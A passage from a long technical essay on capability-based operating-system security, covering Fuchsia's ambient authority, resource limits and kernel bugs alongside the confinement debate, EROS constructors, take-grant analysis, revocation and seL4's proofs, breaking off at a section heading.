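*Original Principles* accepts that the few capabilities every component gets without an offer are a limited form of ambient authority. These include capabilities for managing the component's children and receiving notice when they start or stop. It argues that they are safe because they cover only the component's realm, which is the component and everything below it in the tree. This seems right as far as access goes, since a helper started by Ana's image viewer could reach nothing that the viewer could not. An interface from Fuchsia (2024) for looking up where other components sit in the tree has the same scope.

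Environments are harder to justify. An environment is a set of runners, which start programs of a particular kind, and resolvers, which fetch components from URLs. Fuchsia's *Environments* explains that a child inherits its parent's environment unless the parent assigns a different one, and that most children inherit. The viewer can therefore use the runner for compiled programs even though no manifest offered it. *Original Principles* calls this "a sort of ambient authority" and adds that a component cannot see what its environment contains.

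A hostile component gains little from an inherited runner, because component manager communicates with the runner on the component's behalf, and the component cannot send the runner messages of its own. The developers consider the arrangement acceptable mainly for this reason.

An inherited resolver could be more useful to the viewer. The viewer's developer writes its manifest and could declare a collection there, which would let the viewer create children from URLs it chooses. Those children would get only what the viewer could offer them, plus the same environment. But if a product registered a resolver that fetched components from any web address, the viewer could encode part of a photograph in the address, and the resolver would send it off the device even though the viewer has no network capability. A resolver that accepted only packages the manufacturer had approved would give the viewer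 much less opportunity to do this.

Environments can also carry debugging capabilities. According to Fuchsia's interface definitions, any component in the environment can use one by declaring it in its own manifest, provided component manager allows it. If a debugging service were left in the wrong environment, the viewer could then use it without a chain of offers.

The developers have since added a more explicit way to supply runners. Fuchsia's *class UseRunner* lets a component name its parent, a child, the framework or the environment as the source of its runner. Components can still inherit runners, which saves a lot of typing. Fuchsia's *RFC-0235* (2023) reduces typing for other capabilities by letting components route a whole bundle at once. A reviewer who sees such a route in a manifest still has to look up what the bundle contains.

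### Several components in one process

Zircon keeps one handle table per process, so the kernel treats two components in the same process as a single holder. The runner for compiled programs avoids this by giving each component its own process and job, but other runners don't have to. *Original Principles* gives the example of the runner for Dart programs, which puts several components in one process and isolates their memory only weakly. Fuchsia's current documentation still lists running a component in the runner's own process as an option.

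If the viewer shared a process with a password manager, the language's safety checks would be the main barrier between them. A bug in those checks could let the viewer read the passwords and use the manager's handles. The two manifests would still show separate sandboxes, and the build tools would report no errors in the routes.

Fuchsia's developers deliberately let drivers trade isolation for speed. According to Fuchsia's *Driver framework (DFv2)*, a driver can opt to run in the same process as its parent driver and share its address space. Fuchsia's *RFC-0126* describes a way for drivers in one process to exchange messages faster than through the kernel's channels. According to Fuchsia's April 2026 release notes, the driver for a circuit board can now specify directly which drivers share a process. If one of these drivers mishandles data from a malicious USB device, the attacker may get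 everything held by the other drivers in that process.

The original plan included a more general solution, a container called a compartment, whose boundaries would let product makers choose between safety and speed. The team never built it. The team got most of the performance it wanted from special arrangements for drivers and file systems, and the most promising other use, for programs written with Google's Flutter toolkit, ran into technical trouble. So how well a component is isolated depends on how its runner works as well as on what its manifest says.

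### What a parent can do to its child

A component that requests a network service cannot verify that its parent has supplied the real one. The parent could substitute a program that records every message or returns false answers, and Fuchsia has no safeguard against this. Fuchsia's developers intended parents to have this control, and *Original Principles* says that in capability systems "it's normal for parents to dominate their children". This control also helps with testing, because developers can give a program a fake network and it will behave as it would on a real device.

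This doesn't harm Ana if the viewer has no child programs that matter, but it becomes dangerous when an untrusted program is the parent. If Ana used an application launcher from an unknown developer to start her banking program, the banking program would have to trust every capability it received from the launcher.

Fuchsia is supposed to keep a child's memory private even from its parent, but *Original Principles* describes a way around this protection. A parent could supply a counterfeit runner that behaves mostly like the normal one but adds a thread to the child's process to copy out its private data. The document lists this under the parts of the vision that the team had not achieved, so it counts as a flaw. Such a runner needs to create processes, so Fuchsia's allowlist for components that can do so should make the attack harder for an ordinary application.

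Fuchsia generally does not tell a component which program is at the other end of a connection. The developers wanted to stop services from granting access based on identity, because that would bring back ambient authority. But a service that cannot recognise its clients may be unable to tell that a hundred connections come from one abusive program. The team considered giving each service a scrambled label for each client, so that it could recognise a returning client without learning its identity, but had not built this by 2022.

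### Memory and processor time

Ana's viewer could probably do the most damage by using up the device's memory. Fuchsia's guide to memory reclamation describes thresholds for the whole system but no limit for a single component. On the machine in its example, the system warns programs when free memory falls below 300 MB and sends a critical signal below 150 MB. Well-behaved programs then empty their caches, but a hostile one can ignore the signals and keep allocating. The kernel also discards whatever it can fetch again from storage. If free memory still falls below 50 MB, it shuts down the file systems cleanly and reboots the device.

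The clean shutdown protects data that programs have already saved, but Ana would lose anything unsaved. A job policy could forbid the viewer to create memory objects, but the viewer needs them to decode pictures, and the policy has no quota to limit them. In 2022 the component framework also gave access to only some of the kernel's policies on creating objects, such as the one for processes.

The original, much more ambitious plan was to attribute all storage, memory, processor time, graphics time, power and bandwidth to particular components, and to use those figures to enforce limits. Fuchsia's developers have made progress on attribution. In 2024 they added an interface that lets runners report their components' memory use, and the April 2026 release tracks memory across the processes that host drivers.

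Fuchsia's memory accounting still had gaps in 2026. *RFC-0280* (2026) explains that two kinds of memory object, which give access to another object's contents, reported a size of zero. If a program dropped the original object and kept only these, the memory stayed in use but was not attributed to any program. The developers accepted a fix on 31 March 2026. A hostile program could presumably have used the gap to hide some of its memory use. Accurate figures would let the system identify the program responsible, but something would still have to act on them before the device reboots.

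In 2022, Fuchsia had a similar gap in its control of processor time. Component manager started most components only when another component needed them, but it did not stop them when they were idle or used too much processor time. It does not receive the messages between a client and a service, so it cannot easily detect whether their connection is still in use. Fuchsia was originally meant to promptly stop any process that was running for no reason. Without that, the viewer could go on mining cryptocurrency after Ana had finished with her pictures. The July release notes from Fuchsia (2026) list new measurements of processor load and energy use, along with a way to give the most critical timed work priority when the processor is overloaded. These changes protect important programs better, but they do not cap the viewer's processor time.

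A program may be able to take the device down without exhausting any resource. *Original Principles* reports that many components could not recover from a restart, and that many of these had a setting that reboots the device if they terminate. If the viewer could crash one of those components with a malformed message, the result would be the same as if it had filled the memory.

### Grants that do not last

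Fuchsia's designers also wanted components to store capabilities permanently, in what they called grants. A user could then restart a program, or move to a new device, and carry on from the same place. The team did not build this, although KeyKOS's long-running processes had come close to it decades earlier. In 2022, a Fuchsia component had to acquire its capabilities again after a restart.

The viewer doesn't directly gain any access when it loses its capabilities in a restart, but the ways people work around that loss can be dangerous. If Ana has to pick the same folder for the viewer after every restart, the product's designers may decide to route all her pictures to it permanently.

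A partial replacement called escrow appeared in release notes from Fuchsia (2024). Fuchsia's *Stop a component when it is idle* explains that when a component detects that it is idle, it hands its open connections and other handles to the component framework, along with any data it needs, and exits. When a new message arrives, the framework restarts the component and returns what it stored. The stop is invisible to the component's clients. The system's HTTP client uses escrow, and the July 2026 release adds it to a diagnostics component.

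Escrow exists mainly to save memory, and it depends on the component's cooperation, so it does not help against a program that refuses to stop. Because the framework always delivers the stored handles to the component's next run, stopping and restarting a suspicious program does not necessarily take away what it held. Fuchsia's *Escrow design* says that the framework discards the stored state when it unresolves a component, for example to update it, so that a new version does not receive requests meant for the old one. Unlike a permanent grant, the stored handles also cannot survive a reboot, because they are entries in a running kernel's tables.

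### Grants made at run time

When a component adds children to a collection at run time, the build tools can check only what the component's manifest offers to the whole collection. But if the collection's declaration permits both static and dynamic offers, Fuchsia's interface definitions let the parent add offers for a particular child when creating it.

A launcher that makes such offers could become a confused deputy. Suppose the launcher has access to all of Ana's documents so that it can open each one in the right program. A misleading request from the viewer might cause it to start a helper with access to the tax returns. The manifests would contain no error, because the launcher was allowed to offer the folder. A reviewer reading them could see only that the launcher had access to the documents and that its collection accepted offers at run time.

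The launcher can grant only what its own sandbox lets it offer, so this limit is useful only if the sandbox is kept small. In an earlier version of the framework, a program called sysmgr ran others in a realm that contained almost every system capability, which *Original Principles* cites as an example to avoid. The document suggests that a manifest could set a narrower maximum for run-time grants, which the build tools could check, but this was only an idea in 2022.

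Fuchsia has since come to rely more on decisions made at run time. Fuchsia's *Component bedrock* describes a project to let programs such as the driver framework create components and route capabilities more freely, while keeping the manifests and their checks in place. The security team must approve the project before it is considered complete. According to release notes from Fuchsia (2026), the program that manages drivers now puts them in a type of collection. Some of this is unavoidable, because a system that detects hardware as people plug it in could hardly list every driver's place in advance.

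### Where Fuchsia runs

Google first put Fuchsia on a consumer product in 2021, when it replaced the operating system on its original Nest Hub, a small smart display. The larger Nest Hub Max came next. *Google's Nest Hub Max gets Fuchsia update in Preview Program* reports that Google began with some members of an opt-in testing programme and expected a faster rollout than the first. Google said users would see no substantial changes apart from the new operating system. Replacing a working product's operating system without its owners noticing is good evidence that Fuchsia is practical.

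Google has also worked on microfuchsia, a small version that runs inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer within a real one. OSnews, citing Android Authority, says it might replace the cut-down Android that some phones use for certain secured tasks. In that role, Fuchsia would mostly run sensitive software chosen by the phone's maker. OSnews also speculated that Google's layoffs had ended its larger ambitions for Fuchsia. Development has continued, with releases in January, April and July 2026. The July release includes work on running Linux and Android software.

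None of these products has tested Fuchsia much against hostile third-party programs, because they allow hardly any third-party software. *Original Principles* similarly says, in discussing collections, that the products of 2022 needed little configuration at run time, and that the developers expected this might change if Fuchsia came to more open devices, such as workstations. Five years on smart displays without a famous break-in would therefore be weak evidence of how Ana's viewer would fare. The most likely source of hostile code on a display is probably a web page, and in 2022 the processes inside Chromium, the browser Fuchsia uses, were not separate components. Fuchsia would have to rely heavily on Chromium's own sandbox to separate one page from another.

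A laptop that ran applications from thousands of unknown developers would be a much harder test of Fuchsia. Google launched such a laptop, the Googlebook, in October 2026, but did not use Fuchsia for it. Barr (2026) reports in *You Have Every Reason to Distrust Googlebooks* that it runs on the Android kernel, a version of Linux, and that this lets Google develop the laptop's system and Android together. This commercial reason does not imply that Google found a weakness in Fuchsia. Owners can also run Linux programs on Googlebooks, including AI coding agents such as Claude Code, and Google confines those programs by running the whole Linux terminal in a virtual machine.

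## Can capabilities stop a program from passing on what it holds?

A capability system can stop a program from passing on its capabilities, or the data it reads, through files and messages, but only if the system starts the program without any connection to an outsider. Capabilities alone do not stop a program from signalling through its timing or its use of shared hardware. Beginning in 1984, a series of papers argued that capability systems could not confine a program at all, so some researchers added extra access checks to their designs.

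### A service that sees its customer's data

The problem is older than that dispute. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs somebody else's program, which he called a service, on confidential data. Suppose Ana gives her income figures to a tax calculator from a company she knows nothing about. The calculator needs the figures, so the system cannot protect them by denying it access. If it gets her tax wrong, Ana has the wrong answer as evidence and can ask for her money back, but if it sends her figures to its owner, she will probably never find out. Confining the calculator means preventing it from transmitting information to anyone except its caller. Lampson wanted a method that would work on any program, though he accepted that some programs would stop working under it.

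He listed the ways a service could leak data. If it keeps any memory between calls, it can store Ana's figures and return them the next time its owner calls it. It can write them to a permanent file in the owner's directory, or to a temporary file that the owner reads before the job ends. It can send a message to a program that the owner runs. It can also encode them in the bill, which the owner has to see. Restricting the form of the bill reduces this leak to a few bits or tens of bits.

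A program can also leak data with only permission to read. Some systems do not let one program write to a file while another has it open for reading. The calculator can hold one of its owner's files open to signal a 1 and close it to signal a 0, and the owner's program can tell which by trying to open the file for writing. The two programs can exchange a stream of bits by using two more files as clocks, which show each program when the other is ready. The calculator can also vary its computation and disk use, and another program can detect the pattern from changes in the machine's speed. This method is slow and noisy, but a suitable code will make the message readable.

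Lampson sorted these leaks into storage channels, legitimate channels and covert channels. A storage channel is anything the system keeps that the service can write and an outsider can read, including files, messages and file locks. The bill is a legitimate channel, because the service is supposed to send it. A covert channel is one that nobody intended for communication, such as the calculator's effect on the machine's speed.

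The simplest way to confine a program would be to forbid it to call any other program. Lampson considered this impractical because the ban would have to include system calls. He proposed instead that a confined program may call programs that the customer trusts, and that any other program it calls must be confined too. He also proposed that the customer decide what goes into the remaining channels. Ana, for example, would write her own bill, and the company could publish its prices and refuse the job if the amount is wrong. To control covert channels, the system might have to slow the calculator down or generate fake disk activity. Accepting some leakage and limiting its rate would take fewer resources.

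Steven Lipner replied to Lampson in 1975. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, he concluded that a system could close storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but that closing covert channels would slow it down unreasonably. The argument about capabilities mostly concerns storage channels.

### The case against capabilities

Capabilities are useful partly because a program can hand them to other programs without asking an administrator, but critics saw this as the flaw. If the tax calculator can copy its capability for Ana's figures to anyone it likes, then Ana has to trust the calculator, everyone the calculator trusts, and so on. Miller and colleagues quote several versions of the objection. Li Gong wrote in 1989 that "the right to exercise access carries with it the right to grant access". Paul Karger wrote in 1988 that capability systems have a "fundamental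 inability to solve the confinement problem". Wallach, Balfanz, Dean and Felten, writing about Java programs downloaded from the web, argued that any program that receives a capability must be trusted to protect it, and that there is no limit to how many such programs a user might download.

Most of these papers relied on an argument Earl Boebert made in 1984 about military secrecy levels. A program may read only at or below its own level and write only at or above it, so that secrets never move down. The rule about writing is called the *-property (pronounced "star property"). Boebert imagined a program and a block of memory at a low level, and another program and block at a high level. A trusted service hands out capabilities that follow the two rules. Each program may read and write the block at its own level. The low program may also write to the high block, and the high program may also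 read the low block.

The low program then stores its write capability for the low block in the block itself. The high program is allowed to read the low block, so it can retrieve the capability and use it to copy the secrets there. Every step follows the rules, but together they allow the leak that the rules were meant to prevent.

Miller and colleagues agree that the attack works on the system Boebert described. It requires a program to be able to put a capability anywhere it can put data. In KeyKOS, EROS and most other capability systems, the kernel treats reading data and reading capabilities as different operations, so a system can grant them separately. The high program can then read data from the low block but cannot take capabilities out of it, so the attack fails. It also fails on Fuchsia, where a program cannot pass on a handle by writing its number into memory.

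The objection does hold for designs in which a capability is just a secret number that works for anyone who knows it, as in Amoeba, a research system that ran across several machines. Designers have found ways to confine programs on some such systems, but only by adding something to the design. Signed digital certificates have the same weakness, because the holder can send a copy to anyone. Miller and colleagues suspect that comparing capabilities to door keys has misled people, since someone with a key can copy it for anybody.

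Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* answers Boebert differently, with a small program that stores one number and offers two capabilities, one that only sets the number and one that only reads it. The low program gets the first capability and the high program gets the second. Numbers can pass only from the low program to the high one, and capabilities cannot pass in either direction because the small program rejects anything that isn't a number. Boebert later described his paper as "no more than an offhand remark" and pointed to a 1987 paper by Kain and Landwehr as the more important work. Miller and Shapiro found that that paper's only support for the impossibility claim was Boebert's argument.

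### Following the arrows

The broader reply to the critics relies on the rule that a program can pass a capability only to a program it can already reach. Miller and Shapiro put this as "only connectivity begets connectivity". Whether the calculator can leak therefore depends on which programs and objects are connected.

This example has three programs and two objects. Ana's shell can send requests to the calculator and receive its replies. The calculator can read and write some scratch memory and can read a file of tax tables. A program belonging to the calculator's vendor can also read the tax tables, and it has a network connection. The diagram has an arrow wherever data can flow, from a program to anything it can write and from anything it can read to the program.

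```
Ana's shell <---> calculator <---> scratch memory
                      ^
                      |
                  tax tables ---> vendor's program
```

Ana's figures can go only where the arrows from the calculator lead, which is to the scratch memory and back to Ana's shell. The shell is allowed to have the figures because it is the caller. No arrows lead to the vendor's program, whatever code the calculator contains and however many helper programs it starts. The calculator and the vendor's program share the tax tables, but this is harmless as long as neither can write to them and the system does not reveal who is reading them.

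Suppose somebody lets the calculator write to the tax tables, perhaps to correct an out-of-date rate. Data can now flow both ways between them, and this one extra right is enough to leak Ana's income. The calculator writes it into an unused row, and the vendor's program reads it and sends it over the network. If the tables can store capabilities as well as data, the calculator can also leave a capability for its scratch memory there, which lets the vendor's program read whatever Ana enters from then on.

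Confinement can fail even if the calculator can only read the shared object, as long as the vendor's program can write to it. The vendor's program can store a capability in the object for sending messages to the vendor's program. The calculator can then read that capability and use it to send Ana's figures out. Read-only access to an object is therefore not enough for confinement if the object might contain capabilities that allow more than reading.

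For the same reason, it helps little to forbid copying, as Fuchsia can do by removing a handle's "transfer" right. If the calculator cannot give away its capability for Ana's figures but can still send messages to the vendor, it can read the figures and send those instead. It can also carry out the vendor's requests itself, which Miller and Shapiro call acting as a proxy. A ban on copying does stop the vendor from keeping access after the calculator exits, but confining the calculator requires removing its connection to the vendor.

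### Factories and constructors

Ana can only follow the arrows if she knows what the calculator holds when it starts. The vendor might have included a capability for its own server with the code. Miller and Shapiro compare this to buying a pocket calculator in the days before wireless. The buyer could trust it with financial data, even without trusting the manufacturer, because it visibly had no wires coming out. A calculation service on the manufacturer's website offers no such assurance, because it is already running and the customer cannot see what it is connected to.

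KeyKOS addressed this with factories, programs that create new copies of other programs. In the simplified version that Miller and Shapiro describe, the vendor puts only code into a factory. When Ana asks for a calculator, the factory combines the vendor's code with capabilities that Ana supplies. She can check that the factory is genuine and therefore holds only code, so she knows that the new calculator has only the connections she gave it. Karger had written of a fundamental inability to solve the problem, but acknowledged eight pages later that KeyKOS solved it with factories.

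Most real programs need more than code, such as a library, a file of tax tables or a helper program, and the vendor has to supply capabilities for those. EROS therefore used a more elaborate version called a constructor. Its designer explained the procedure on a mailing list (Shapiro 2005, *The EROS Constructor*). A constructor is part of the trusted computing base, and every program on EROS starts from one.

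The vendor's tools first request a new, empty constructor from a system service called the metaconstructor. They then add capabilities to it one at a time, specifying where each should go in any process the constructor creates. Finally, they seal the constructor, after which nobody can add anything to it. A constructor can create processes only after it has been sealed.

The constructor tests each capability as the vendor's tools add it. Shapiro gave the rules in another message two days later. A capability is safe if it is both read-only and "weak", or if it is one of the few that the kernel implements and that EROS's designers consider harmless by definition. A capability for another sealed constructor is safe if that constructor certifies that everything it creates is safe by the same rules. Any other capability counts as a way out, and the constructor it was added to records that its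 programs will not be confined.

The weak restriction solves the problem of the capability hidden in the tax tables. When a program uses a weak capability to fetch a second capability out of an object, the kernel makes the second one weak and read-only too. If the kernel cannot weaken it, as with a capability for sending messages, the program gets an empty capability that does nothing. So the calculator can follow a chain of references of any length without reaching anything it can write to. The rule about other constructors lets a vendor build a large application from many confined programs without anyone having to examine the whole application at once.

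Before creating a calculator, Ana's shell can query the constructor to check whether the new program would hold any capability to the outside world other than those she provides. The constructor ran the necessary tests earlier, so it returns the result immediately, however large the program is. If the program would hold no other such capabilities, the shell supplies a source of storage, a share of processor time and whatever else Ana has chosen, and the constructor starts the program. If it would hold others, Ana can refuse to run it or keep her tax figures away from it.

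The customer must authorise any exception to confinement. Suppose the calculator needs the network to fetch new tax rates. If the vendor builds the connection in, the constructor will report that the program is not confined. The vendor can instead leave the connection out and ask the customer to supply it. EROS treats any capability the customer provides as authorised, so the constructor will still certify the program. The certificate therefore covers only what the vendor supplied. If Ana provides an unrestricted network connection, a certified calculator can send her figures anywhere. On Fuchsia, a parent component is likewise responsible for the capabilities it gives its children.

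An attacker could still supply a fake constructor that always returns the reassuring answer, so the shell can query the metaconstructor to check whether the constructor came from it. The shell can rely on the metaconstructor being genuine because the system's software provided it when creating Ana's account. Shapiro admits that an attacker who can both replace the metaconstructor and get Ana to use a fake constructor would defeat the scheme. He suggests that where users are inexperienced, an administrator might let only the system's installer create constructors.

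A program that stores encryption keys needs memory that no one else can access, but Ana might have supplied memory that she can also read. EROS programs therefore also check that their storage comes from a genuine source. According to Shapiro, they did this every time the system created a process. They used the confinement check less often. The shell made it all the time, but most other programs made it only in special cases, such as running untrusted code, because the shell's check on a program also covers everything that program starts.

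### What Shapiro and Weber proved

In 2000, Shapiro and Samuel Weber published a proof that EROS "uses a correct test of confinement", in the words of the University of Cambridge Computer Laboratory. They modelled a capability system mathematically, with a rule for each operation a program can carry out. They showed that if a new program's initial capabilities pass the constructor's tests, no sequence of those operations will let it affect anything outside, except through capabilities the customer authorised. This is a much stronger result than testing the system could give, because it applies to every possible program and to programs that cooperate.

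The proof assumes that the system controls the movement of capabilities separately from the movement of data, which the system in Boebert's example does not do. Miller and colleagues treat the proof as applying to any capability system that meets this condition. The proof also assumes that the real kernel behaves like the model. Shapiro reported what he called a fairly serious effort to check EROS's code against the model with automated tools, but said that bugs were certainly still possible. The model does not cover covert channels, so a program that passes every test can still signal to a cooperating program by varying how heavily it uses the processor.

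### Can anyone compute where a right will end up?

The constructor's test is quick because it rejects any capability that might let the program send something out, whether or not the program would ever use it that way. The safety problem is the more general question of whether a particular program could ever obtain a particular right, given the system's current state. The best-known result comes from Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, who showed in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) that, "under surprisingly weak assumptions", no algorithm can answer this question in general.

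Harrison and colleagues started from the access matrix, the table of programs and objects from the first section, and allowed a designer to choose any set of rules for changing it. For example, a rule might let a program that owns a file give another program the right to read it. They showed that such rules can imitate any computer. The cells along the table's diagonal act as the computer's memory, and the rules change them step by step, so that a certain right appears in the table if and only if the imitated computation ends. Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every computation, whether it will end. An algorithm for the safety problem could tell whether the right will ever appear, and therefore whether the computation will end, so it cannot exist either.

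Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found two errors in the paper. One is in its proof about a restricted case, in which each rule makes only a single change to the table. The main result survives, but people often read too much into it. Miller and Shapiro point out that it shows somebody could design a protection system whose safety no algorithm can decide, but leaves open whether any particular system is like that. They count at least three systems for which researchers have proved that an algorithm can decide safety. One of these proofs appeared in the same year as the main result. According to O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in 1976 whose safety an algorithm can decide in time proportional to the system's size.

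That work led to the take-grant model, the classic way to analyse capability systems. Elkaduwe, Klein and Elphinstone set out its rules in *Verified Protection Model of the seL4 Microkernel*. Programs and objects are points, and each arrow between them carries a set of rights. A program with the "take" right over another can copy any right the other holds, and one with the "grant" right can give the other any right it holds itself. A program can also create new points and remove its own rights.

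The direction of the arrows matters less than it seems to. Suppose program P has the take right over program Q, and P can also read a secret file. It looks as if rights can flow only from Q to P. But if the two cooperate, Q can get access to the file in four steps:

1. Q creates a new object V, and so holds the take and grant rights over it.
2. P takes from Q the right to grant things to V.
3. P grants V the right to read the file.
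4. Q takes that right from V.

If every program is potentially hostile, two programs with a take or grant arrow between them in either direction can end up sharing everything they hold. An algorithm therefore only has to find which programs are connected by a chain of such arrows, and it can do that by visiting each arrow once.

seL4 uses a variation on this model. It has no take right, so a capability moves only when its sender has the authority to pass it. A program also needs a capability for unused memory before it can create anything. Elkaduwe and colleagues proved, with a computer checking every step, that safety is decidable under these rules and that a system can keep groups of programs isolated. An isolated group can neither gain authority from outside nor give any away, and it can never obtain more physical memory than it started with. The last guarantee would have stopped Ana's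 image viewer from filling the device's memory.

This proof covered a model of seL4's rules. According to the seL4 project's repository, the model has no connection to the kernel's code. In *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, Sewell, Winwood and colleagues later proved a limit on how authority can spread that does extend to the code. The initial distribution of capabilities also has to be right. For some configurations, seL4 provides a language for listing every capability in a system and a program proven to set up the system to match that list at boot.

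Take-grant analysis assumes that every program might do anything its capabilities allow, even a program written to enforce a limit. It would treat Miller and Shapiro's one-way number program as if it might hand the low program's capabilities to the high program, although its few lines of code plainly never do. Jaradin, Spiessens and Van Roy (2005) consider the model too crude for this reason, and propose one that can account for what particular programs do. Their model's answers are still approximate, but err on the side of caution. An administrator can reasonably combine the two approaches by assuming the worst of the tax calculator and reading the code of the small programs around it.

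### Taking access back

Suppose Ana lets an accountant's program read her tax folder until April. If the folder has an access list, she can then remove the program from it. In the standard capability model, only the program can remove a capability from its own table, so critics concluded that owners could not take access back. Chander, Dean and Mitchell called revocation "infeasible" in 2001, in a passage that Miller and colleagues quote.

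In 1974, David Redell described a way to revoke access. Ana creates a small program, a forwarder, and gives the accountant a capability for the forwarder instead of the folder. The forwarder passes each request on to the folder and returns the reply. Ana keeps a separate capability that lets her disconnect the forwarder from the folder. When she uses it in May, the accountant's program still holds its capability but can no longer use it to reach the folder. If the program had passed that capability to a colleague, the colleague loses access at the same moment, even if Ana doesn't know the colleague exists.

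Every request now takes an extra step, and several steps if people put forwarders in front of forwarders. Karger suggested that a system could record where each chain leads and go there directly, and KeyKOS and EROS both did this. Ana also has to plan ahead. If she gave out a direct capability in January, creating a forwarder in May will not let her take it back. Nor can she take back anything the accountant's program has already read.

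Cutting the forwarder may not revoke capabilities that the folder has returned through it. If the accountant's program asks the folder for a file and gets a direct capability for it, that capability will keep working after Ana cuts the forwarder. Programmers prevent this with a membrane, a forwarder that also wraps every capability passing through it in either direction, so that cutting the membrane revokes them all.

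Forwarders also make it harder to investigate a break-in. Karger and Herbert proposed a tool to list everyone with access to a compromised object. Miller and Shapiro observe that the list would include Ana's forwarder but not the accountant. Such a list becomes less informative as people limit the access they give out more carefully.

In *Analysing Object-Capability Security*, Murray tested membranes with a model checker, a tool that explores every possible order of events in a small system. He modelled each design in a programming language where only one object runs at a time and in an operating system where many processes run at once. A plain membrane worked in both, but a revocable one worked only in the language. On an operating system, Ana can revoke access and receive confirmation after the membrane has checked that access is allowed but before it sends the request on, so the request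 still goes through.

This flaw lets through requests that were already in progress, but the next request fails. That may be tolerable if the late request reads a folder, but not if it deletes one. A revoker could presumably wait for pending requests to finish before it confirms the revocation. Murray found a more serious failure in a design for sealing a capability in a box that only one program can open. On an operating system, an attacker who timed a request well could get the contents without the box. He stresses that these results apply to particular implementations, and that a version designed for an operating system might work.

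seL4 has revocation built into its kernel. The kernel records which capabilities came from which others, and a program that holds the original can remove everything derived from it in a single operation. Elkaduwe and colleagues explain that this is mainly for reclaiming resources. A supervisor that created a group of programs out of one block of memory can revoke the capability for that block, and the group loses all its authority. Ana would not need a forwarder, although she would still have to keep the original capability. On Fuchsia, the process that serves a folder can close the channel to it, which has much the same effect as cutting a forwarder. A handle directly to a block of memory has no process in between that could do this.

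### Do the defenders argue fairly?

Not everybody accepts these replies. In a 2015 discussion on a cryptography mailing list, Jerry Leichter said he admired the paper by Miller and colleagues but thought it "cheats a bit". He complained that when somebody says capabilities cannot do something, they describe an extension that can, but they never allow access lists to be extended in the same way. He recalled that the VMS operating system combined a file's own list with others for the process, the group and the whole system, so a list attached to a running program could affect what the program could do. He also thought Miller and colleagues had picked examples that suited capabilities.

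Bill Frantz, a supporter of capabilities since the 1970s, replied that the paper uses no extensions, and that several systems of the kind it defends were running in that decade. He seems to be right about forwarders and factories, which are ordinary programs that need no change to the rules. Leichter has a better case against the weak restriction in EROS, which is an additional rule in the kernel, but a read-only membrane could provide the same protection, though more slowly. Leichter's point about VMS is fair, but a combined list would still not have shown which of its two authorities Hardy's compiler should use for each file.

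Peter Gutmann was harsher in the same discussion. He compared the paper by Miller and colleagues to imaginary papers defending monorails and communism, and said that anyone can demolish myths with carefully chosen examples and solutions that do not have to work in practice. A proof does not answer this objection about practice. The best practical evidence is from Shapiro, who reported that nearly all programs on EROS were confined, and that designing for confinement also made programs easier to test and to recover after a fault. He conceded that the benefit was hard to measure. The programs he described had been written for EROS, and he believed that developers would not keep to this structure unless the system checked it.

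## How far can the kernel be trusted to enforce the limits?

seL4 can be trusted much more than Zircon to enforce capabilities, because seL4's developers have proved that its code makes every check its specification requires. The proofs cover only some processors, and they assume that the hardware and a small amount of unproved code work correctly. Zircon has no such proof, and outside researchers have found bugs that let an ordinary program crash it, take it over or skip a capability check.

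Zircon and seL4 also differ in size. Popov, a Linux kernel developer, counted more than 170 system calls in Zircon (*A Kernel Hacker Meets Fuchsia OS*, PT SWARM, 2022), far more than a typical microkernel has. Zircon was written in C++ at the time, and one memory error in C++ can corrupt unrelated data. The proved part of seL4 is about 10,000 lines of C, a language with the same weakness.

A small kernel has less code in which to make mistakes, but it can still contain some. *The Jury Is In* (Biggs, Lee and Heiser, 2018) takes half a bug per thousand lines of code as the most optimistic estimate. At that rate, a kernel of seL4's size that had not been formally verified would have about five bugs, and one may be enough for an attacker.

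### Attacks on Zircon

In 2020, researchers at the security company Quarkslab spent a few days looking for bugs in Fuchsia. *A look at the new Fuchsia Operating System* describes several they found in the USB and Bluetooth drivers, which run as ordinary processes. One USB driver asked a newly attached device for the size of a table, set aside that much memory, and then requested the whole table. A malicious device could give a larger size the second time, causing the driver to go beyond that memory. An attacker who exploits a memory bug in a USB driver on Fuchsia gets the driver's process and the handles it holds, whereas on Linux, where USB drivers run inside the kernel, the attacker can control the whole machine.

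The Bluetooth bugs did even less damage, because an attacker could only use them to crash Bluetooth. The code did not properly check the length of some incoming packets, but the functions it used to read them made their own checks and stopped the component.

Two bugs in the kernel were much more serious. A program with a handle to one of its own threads could put an illegal value in a processor register, which crashed the whole machine. A related mistake let a program make the kernel treat the program's data as the kernel's own while the kernel was handling an error. The researchers used this to run their own code with the kernel's privileges, on a machine without two processor features that make such attacks harder. Exploiting either bug required no unusual capability, because Fuchsia lets any program create threads by default. If Ana's image viewer had exploited one of these bugs, even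 the strictest manifest would not have helped. Google has fixed all the bugs that Quarkslab reported.

Quarkslab concluded that Fuchsia's design makes most common bugs uninteresting to an attacker but cannot protect the lowest layers of the kernel. Its researchers also thought attackers would find other components easier to attack than the kernel, especially those that hold useful handles.

Two years later, Popov took a different approach and planned to find kernel bugs by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Developers of unproved kernels depend heavily on this method. According to *A Survey of Operating System Kernel Fuzzing* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), an automatic service called syzbot has reported over 5,000 bugs in Linux. Fuzzing also misses a lot. Linux supports more than 13,000 devices that use PCI, a common way of connecting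 hardware, but the emulator widely used by researchers imitates fewer than 130 of them. Popov tried to run syzkaller, a well-known kernel fuzzer, on Fuchsia, but it no longer worked there as it had in 2020.

So he added an artificial bug to Zircon's timer code that made the kernel keep using an object after freeing its memory. He used this bug to take control of the kernel from an ordinary component, then modified the kernel to log a message whenever a process started. He had switched off two protective processor features to keep the experiment simple. The experiment shows how much an attacker could gain from one such bug, but not how many real ones Zircon contains.

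Popov also found that control of the kernel was less immediately useful to an attacker than on Linux, because Fuchsia has no superuser to become. He thought an attacker would have to interfere with the messages between components. I don't find this very reassuring, because code with the kernel's privileges can read any program's memory and change any handle table.

### A check that the kernel skipped

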